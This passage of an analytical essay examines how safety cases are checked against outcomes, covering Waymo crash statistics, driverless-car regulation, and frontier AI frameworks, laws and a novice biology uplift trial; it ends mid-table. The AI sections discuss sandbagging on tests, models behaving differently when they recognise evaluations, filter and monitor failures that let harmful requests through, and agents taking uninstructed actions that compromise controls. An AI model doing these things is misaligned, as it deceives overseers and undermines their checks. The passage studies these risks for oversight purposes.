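The operator can restrict the fleet while it investigates. Suppose nine of the misses happened on rainy nights, which account for only 5,000 of the encounters. The miss rate was then 18 per 10,000 on rainy nights and 0.7 per 10,000 the rest of the time. If the operator keeps the cars off the road on rainy nights, it needs to test the restricted fleet on new encounters, because it chose that restriction after seeing when the misses happened. Three misses in the other 45,000 encounters are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up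 to 1.7 per 10,000.

If the investigation finds no such pattern, the operator has to decide whether its overall claim still holds. The best estimate of the miss rate is now 2.4 per 10,000 encounters, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 4.2. If one miss in 100 leads to a collision, the estimated collision rate is 2.4 per million encounters, with a range from 1.2 to 4.2. The right response depends on the limit the operator has promised to meet.

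| Limit on collisions per million encounters | Position after the first year | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The whole range is below the limit | Revise the model and keep the claim, with a smaller margin |
| 3 | The best estimate is below the limit but the top of the range is above it | Restrict the fleet until there is more evidence |
| 2 | The best estimate is above the limit | Withdraw the claim, and stop or add another safeguard |

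The table relies on a rate of one collision per 100 misses, which has hardly been tested against the record. At that rate, twelve misses would produce only 0.12 collisions on average, so a year without a collision is no reason to believe the figure. The FAA similarly relied on a guess about how often pilots would fail when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

### Revising a model without losing the test

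An operator that revises its model must keep it possible to refute. Suppose the imaginary operator replaces the assumed miss rate with the latest observed one after each bad year. The fleet has 50,000 encounters a year.

| Year | Misses predicted | Misses recorded | Chance of at least that many if the model is right | Revised rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 0.6% | 4.4 |
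| 3 | 22 | 35 | 0.6% | 7.0 |

The model has failed all three of its tests, and the fleet has missed 69 pedestrians when the original case predicted 15. A reviewer who sees only the latest edition of the safety case will find nothing wrong, because the revised model matches each year's record exactly at the end of that year.

The operator can prevent this by keeping every old prediction in the safety case, next to what happened. Before the second year begins, it should set the number of misses that would refute the new rate. It should also give a reason for changing the rate, such as a camera that performs badly in rain, because the reason can be tested separately. The limit on collisions should stay the same, since people can tolerate no more collisions than before. After two failed revisions, the operator should conclude that it does not understand why the cars miss pedestrians and that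 a third new rate will not solve the problem.

Some offshore companies want to revise their models continuously. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) examines one such method, the risk barometer. Its users score the condition of each safety barrier from maintenance and operating data, convert the scores into failure probabilities and recalculate the risk. Stanley proposes a similar method that uses Bayesian updating from maintenance records. Both methods could warn an operator that its equipment is deteriorating, but a risk estimate can follow the maintenance data closely and still be wrong. Someone has to check whether leaks are more common when the calculated risk is high. The 2019 paper suggests comparing the barometer with past accidents, another method and expert judgement. Only the comparison with accidents uses observed outcomes,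 and it mainly tests whether the method covers the right causes.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars probably provide more data on real accidents than any other use of AI. Most of the useful data come from the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

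| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own crashes. Errors in the human benchmark could matter more. For instance, without the allowance for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, outside the table's range.

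The reduction also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7, and those that injured cyclists from 65 to 9. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

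*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes in the United States. This method needs no mileage data, but it gives no crash rates, as the paper acknowledges, and a larger share of one crash type doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, against 17% in the human benchmark, although Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the benchmark.

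The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's page includes an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later 200 million miles added 46, or 0.23 per million. If the rate had been constant, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The software may have improved, but Waymo also expanded to new places, and it may have changed how it counts. Waymo (2025) keeps a public log of changes to its data and methods, with links to old versions, so outsiders can look into this. An improving average does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe. Phil Koopman, who studies driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change can bring new problems.

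The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The 68% covers crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS had to judge this from the description of each crash, and it excluded most of the crashes, including many trivial scrapes. It counted 64 Waymo crashes, against roughly 200 expected at the human rate. For the advantage to disappear, IIHS would need to have wrongly excluded about 136 others, which seems unlikely.

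The IIHS result is reassuring because Waymo did not make the judgements. But both comparisons use crash reports that Waymo files with the federal government, so neither would reveal a missing report. Their results for San Francisco also differ considerably, with IIHS finding 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo reporting 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may also contribute to the difference.

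Nobody can repeat the exercise for Waymo's competitors, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes by Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate without their mileage.

### Disputes over the benchmark

The most common objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That reply is fair if the question is whether robotaxis reduce injuries today, but it does not show that a Waymo drives better than a careful person. Careful drivers would match Waymo's injury rate if they had about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes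 per mile than the average driver.

Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, which can lower their injury counts because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that its counts include people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is on board, have fallen by the same 82%. This largely resolves the objection for injuries in general.

One weakness of the method is that Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two drivers collide while avoiding it, Waymo does not count the crash. Police data also omit vehicles that were not in the collision, so the comparison is consistent. But if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than human drivers do, the comparison would not show it.

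A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. Its main finding, according to Gothamist, was that Waymo had 1.5 times as many crashes per mile involving a serious injury or death. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* objects that this figure depends on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, compared with 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the New York fleet. At the New York rate, Waymo would have had two such crashes on average, and the chance of three or more would be about a third. The report itself conceded that the rates might be comparable. It also found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall, at 0.71 per million miles compared with 2.15.

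The New York count of serious crashes is also suspiciously low. It implies that about one injury crash in 235 was serious, compared with about one in 12 in the police data behind Waymo's benchmark. Slower traffic in New York could hardly explain such a large difference. More likely, the two sets of records define a serious injury differently, or one of them is incomplete. The researchers have cited discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, so the ratio of 1.5 may not hold once these are corrected.

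### Deaths, and a danger that crash rates missed

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The company has now driven close to 275 million miles, which would be enough to show a fatality rate no worse than the human average only if the fleet had been involved in no deaths. City Journal mentions two fatal crashes in the first 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone riding in the Waymo. At 95% confidence, two fatal crashes are compatible with any rate from 0.1 to 3.3 per 100 million miles. The American average of about one death per 100 million miles is well within that range, although that average also covers freeways and country roads.

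The record for serious injuries is not enough to establish the risk of fatal crashes, because deaths may have different causes. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause, because the human crash record does not include them.

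Waymo's behaviour around school buses shows that a danger can go undetected even when crash statistics are good. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop arm to let children cross. Streetsblog NYC reported in April 2026 that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta kept driving past the arms while children were getting off. Waymo recalled its software because of the problem.

Crash statistics don't include a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a year and illegally passes 1% of them, and that a child is in the way once in every 1,000 illegal passes. The fleet would make 100 illegal passes a year but injure a child only about once in ten years, which nobody would notice in a total of 183 injury crashes. An indicator that counted the illegal passes and the stopped buses the cars met could reveal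 the fault within weeks, but only if someone thought of school buses when choosing the indicators.

Waymo's published crash data has the same limitation. Waymo says that comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers helps to validate its safety case after deployment. The comparison does test whether the cars crash less often than people, which any sensible safety case would predict. But it does not include the crash rates that Waymo predicted before releasing each version, so a version that crashed twice as often as its engineers expected could still crash much less often than human drivers.

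### What the law requires of driverless cars

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a regulation for approving vehicles and a global technical regulation. The drafts relied heavily on the safety case and on monitoring in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

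The law firm Sidley's (2026) account of the draft technical regulation describes the safety case as central. Under the draft, the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or further tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and to fit equipment that records safety data. According to the article, the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

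Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles and monitor how well authorised vehicles meet them. It leaves much of the detail about evidence and reporting to later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Both sets of rules require more than average driving. The UN rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the British principles must aim for the level of safety that "careful and competent" drivers achieve. Police records can't supply a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Before release, Waymo compares its software in simulation with a model of a sober, attentive driver. A regulator could ask each manufacturer to predict from such simulations how often its cars will brake late or fail to detect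 a pedestrian, and then compare those predictions with reports from service.

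## What AI developers' safety cases are required to show

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both have crash records. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are trying to prevent harms they hope never to observe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Their safety cases therefore rely mainly on tests of the model and its safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

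### Three arguments and the predictions in them

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), lists three arguments that these safety cases typically use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the capability. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. Each argument includes a prediction that later events could contradict.

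| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | People who try to get dangerous help from the model will fail | Someone succeeds, in a later test or in real use |
| Control | Safeguards will stop nearly all harmful attempts | More attempts get through than the developer expected |
| Alignment | The model will rarely attempt harm, whether or not anyone is watching | Records of its work show more attempts than the developer expected |

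A developer tests whether a model is unable to cause a harm by giving it tasks related to that harm. Suppose testers make 200 independent attempts to get working help with a cyberattack, and all of them fail. By the same calculation as for accident-free years, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 150 of 10,000 later attempts by users would succeed. Some users may also be more skilled than the testers, or have tools that didn't exist when the test was run. The model might also do badly on purpose during the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

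Control arguments often depend on the assumption that several safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter misses one malicious request in 100 and a monitor misses one harmful answer in 50. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 5,000 gets past both. But a request worded to get past the filter may also produce an answer that the monitor doesn't recognise as harmful. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that the filter has missed, one in 200 gets through, which is 25 times as many. Testing the filter and the monitor separately would not reveal that their failures are linked.

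An alignment argument has a further problem, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of the tests, the developer measures a 10% rate. If it learns to recognise nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research have reported a similar drop in scheming, from over 10% to under 1%, after a form of training called deliberative alignment. The training may well have worked, but the two percentages alone cannot rule out that the model became better at recognising tests.

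Developers can check control and alignment predictions against their own records if they log what their models do and someone reads enough of the logs. Predictions that a model is unable to help cause serious harm are harder to check after deployment, because a person who gets useful help with a weapon has a strong reason to hide it, and the developer may see only an ordinary-looking conversation.

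### How safety engineers judge these cases

AI developers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) concludes that AI safety cases differ significantly from the original method. It argues that if developers justify safety cases by their use in older industries, they also need to adopt those industries' techniques. Otherwise, according to the paper, the justification fails, and developers should simply say that they are presenting evidence at the time of release.

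Some criticism concerns the structure of the argument. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. As with valve tests at a gas plant, a developer has to connect the test to real conditions by explaining why a model that fails a set of hacking exercises would also fail against a real target.

Feakins and colleagues raise a larger concern, that developers mostly argue for a model's safety at release, on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. A safety case for an AI model should likewise explain choices about training data, training methods and the organisation doing the work, and the developer should maintain the case until it retires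 the model.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate the load on a wing from its design, but AI developers have no such way to work out from their training decisions what a model will be able to do. Stelling and colleagues note that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably. Developers rely on late tests partly because they have few alternatives. A record of earlier decisions would still help a reviewer find out why a prediction failed.

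The definition of a hazard also affects what anyone can test. Feakins and colleagues discuss a framework by Clymer and colleagues that covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard, since it can cause smaller harms too. Under a definition that starts at thousands of deaths, a developer could have years of troubling incidents and none that counts. If the safety case treats the wrong goal itself as the hazard, each smaller incident provides some evidence about it, as a near miss does at a nuclear plant.

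Feakins and colleagues say less about numbers. Nearly all the analyses they reviewed are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on AI. They observe that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and so would probability multiplied by severity. They propose using the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. But that comparison also needs a finite severity, because any reduction in the risk of an infinite harm would be worth any cost.

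Their worked examples have the same gap. In one, a developer cannot remove all the material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, so it trains the model with human feedback and then adds deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. The example does not estimate how much risk each step removes. A reviewer could confirm that the developer had taken every step but could not tell from later incidents whether the remaining risk was larger than expected.

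Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues consider this a fair description of "paper safety", in which engineers write a document to confirm what they have already decided, and they believe that proper risk management would prevent it. That belief also needs support, since Habli, a co-author, had earlier found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort, even in the industries that invented them. Departing from established practice may be a mistake, but nobody has shown how much it reduces safety.

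### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a developer commits in its framework to comparing its risk estimates with later incidents, failing to do so could be a violation, but if it commits only to assessing risks appropriately, a violation will be hard to show.

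*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the Act. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then have the power to verify their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Those decisions will determine how much officials can verify, since a vague framework contains few predictions to compare with reported incidents.

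The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Developers therefore have less freedom under these rules than under California's to decide what a framework contains. A framework can still meet the criteria and make incorrect predictions, just as an offshore operator could submit a complete safety case that relied on a leak rate nobody had checked.

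Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Developers have begun to write documents specifically for these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent human oversight. The limited coverage of internal models matters because some risks arise before release, and the British government's AI Security Institute says that risks are now emerging earlier, during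 development.

The US federal government has issued voluntary guidance on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A shared definition is a useful start because companies can't compare their totals if they count different things. Two companies could still classify the same event differently, depending on which actions they consider "significant".

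Interpreting a count of incidents also requires a measure of exposure. Suppose a developer predicts one control incident per 100,000 agent runs and later reports 25. That matches the prediction if the developer made 2.5 million runs. For one million runs, the prediction implies ten incidents, and the chance of 25 or more would be about 0.005%. A regulator that receives only the incident reports cannot distinguish these cases, just as researchers cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors without their mileage.

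### The developers' own rules

Most of the detailed requirements come from the companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before deployment, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

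OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". The British benchmark for offshore refuges included one, so evidence of a higher failure rate would have shown that an operator had missed the benchmark. OpenAI's leaders can say after an incident that the safeguards were insufficient, but they can't tell from the wording in advance which result would prove it.

The choice of which risks to track also limits what a safety case covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in this category. It put sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and the undermining of safeguards in a research category, for which it was still developing threat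 models and evaluations. This is a sensible way to organise research, but an inability argument for a tracked risk assumes that the model is not sandbagging. OpenAI could therefore have a mature test for cyber capabilities without a mature way to detect sandbagging on it.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that the company is building towards, and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*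 notes that the post's guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to internal or external deployment.

Seven weeks later the company said it had introduced safety cases as one of several new processes. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The reviews may involve the same advisory group and board committee as the Preparedness Framework. Both statements can be true if the November safety cases are an early version of what OpenAI hopes to achieve, but an outsider would need to see one to judge how close it is to that goal.

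At the end of November OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human capabilities until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common benchmarks. Perplexity is fairly easy to measure and compare, but a limit based on it would assume that monitoring becomes unreliable at about the same perplexity in every model, and researchers would have to test that.

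Anthropic's 2025 policy required something close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from that year, quotes a commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. According to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page, the rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

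A Risk Report could make predictions precise enough for Anthropic to check against later events. The change to the pause commitment affects what happens if those predictions prove wrong. In the earlier driverless car example, the operator had to restrict or withdraw the fleet once its estimated collision rate exceeded the limit. Under Anthropic's new policy, its response to inadequate safeguards depends partly on how far ahead its competitors are, which is not evidence about the risk.

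Google DeepMind's framework also includes safety cases. Under the 2025 version, internal councils review the company's response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. As at OpenAI, the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough either work for the company that wants to use the model or sit on its governing bodies.

### How SaferAI rated the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

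| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling belongs to the first area, together with classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. Stelling and colleagues want developers to model how a risk could turn into harm and use that model to justify their thresholds. If an AI model reaches a given capability, the developer should be able to explain why a given safeguard keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. The low scores suggest that few frameworks commit companies to this reasoning. But the 16% is an average over several kinds of criteria, so it does not measure how many companies have outsiders check their risk models.

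Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable criteria for them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. An internal auditor could at least compare a company's old predictions with its incident records, even if the company kept both confidential.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgement, that written commitments may differ from what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present without grading its quality. A careful company that writes little could therefore score badly. A company could also score well by promising external validation, even if the reviewer it hires finds nothing. Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy it has since replaced.

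The combined score of 54% probably overstates the industry's performance a little, because it takes the highest of 12 scores on each criterion. If all 12 companies deserved 20% on every criterion and the graders' errors had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the highest of the 12 scores would average about 36%. The graders' real errors may be smaller, since they published their reasons for all 780 scores and anyone can dispute them. Even so, some of the gap between 18% and 54% could come from grading errors.

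### Independent verification and the timing of standards

In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues recommended that California strengthen the outside organisations that evaluate AI models and assess developers' claims, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later policies.

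The British proposal would give a regulator much more power. It comes from *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access.

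The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims. It could halt high-risk training or tests, block or postpone a release, and shut down a service whose risks the company cannot control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, much as a material change to an offshore platform does.

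Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Having ministers set the limits would stop developers from deciding after the fact what "acceptable" meant, one of the problems that Stelling and colleagues found. The committee also wants developers to report incidents and near misses. The American nuclear precursor programme depended on a similar legal duty.

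"Independent verification" could mean that an evaluator repeats a developer's tests and gets the same results, which would show that the developer reported them honestly. It could also mean showing that the tests predict what happens in use, which is harder and requires data from use. A regulator that accepted the first kind of check as proof of safety would repeat Boeing's mistake with its simulator trials, which left out most of the alerts.

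There is also a serious argument for waiting to set rules. Ziosi and colleagues warn that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, though delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. If a 2024 law had required a particular test of cyber capabilities, developers might still be passing it after it no longer provided much information about their models. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its setting.

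In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it wants to develop best practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI has proposed international standards for measuring capabilities and reporting incidents, with common severity levels. It says these would not automatically lead to licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

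Companies have an obvious interest in standards that they write themselves and that cannot stop a release, but that does not make the argument for waiting wrong. The argument is stronger against rules that prescribe a particular test or risk model, because these could soon be out of date. Developers could still use any method they liked under a rule that required them to write down their predictions before release and keep records of incidents and of how much their models were used. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts were able to change how they calculated precursor risks several times because plants had been filing event reports all along.

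## AI risk claims compared with what happened

People who model catastrophic AI risks have almost no event reports to compare with their models, whereas American nuclear analysts have decades of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, asks how anyone could show that such a model is right. The standard method, retrospective validation, tests a model's predictions against outcomes already observed. It doesn't work here because the catastrophes that the models are meant to help prevent have not happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well enough to use them instead.

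### Partial remedies

The workshop paper recommends testing the components of a risk model that can be tested, for example by comparing an uplift study's result with the number already in the model. As with equipment failure rates, this comparison has to happen before anyone updates the number.

The participants also wanted modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each one and how confident they are in it. For example, a risk model might assume that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure, based on a study of AI models from 2025. If the list names those models, the modeller will know which number needs new evidence when a company releases a much more capable model. Such a list would also have shown Dutch officials that their leak rate for loading hoses might have come from data on washing machines.

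The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence, such as a novel kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption, should trigger an update. As in the hypothetical driverless car example, the old numbers should stay in the list next to the new ones.

Jackson and colleagues also favour keeping several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions. They argue that agreement between the models about which safeguard helps most may matter more than the accuracy of any one model's estimate of the total risk. This is reasonable for a company choosing between safeguards. Because the models may share the same errors, it helps less with a safety case, which usually claims that the total risk is acceptably low.

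### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of one such component, a randomised trial of whether AI models help inexperienced people do practical laboratory work in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

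Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

A risk model for biological attacks would multiply the number of people who try by the chance that each gets through every stage. The trial tests one assumption in that model, how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks. It provides no evidence about how many people would try, and little about the other stages, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project.

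The researchers registered the main outcome before the participants began, and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know the groups either. The researchers relaxed some criteria along the way, including the threshold for producing enough virus, which they lowered after the trial ended. They were still blind to the groups then, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one of them.

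The trial's main weakness is that few people succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

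After the trial, the researchers chose to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps are far from independent, because anyone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

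The trial therefore gives some evidence of a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 and makes a very large one unlikely. It does not show whether later models would give a larger benefit. The AI often gave participants wrong technical answers, which a better model might get right. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and people may become more skilled at it. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A safety case for a 2026 model that cited the trial would be relying on evidence from older models.

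A new model that scores higher on biology tests does not necessarily help novices more. The models in the trial already did well on such tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Only repeating the trial with later models would show how much they help novices.

### What forecasters expected

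Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
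|---|---|---|---|
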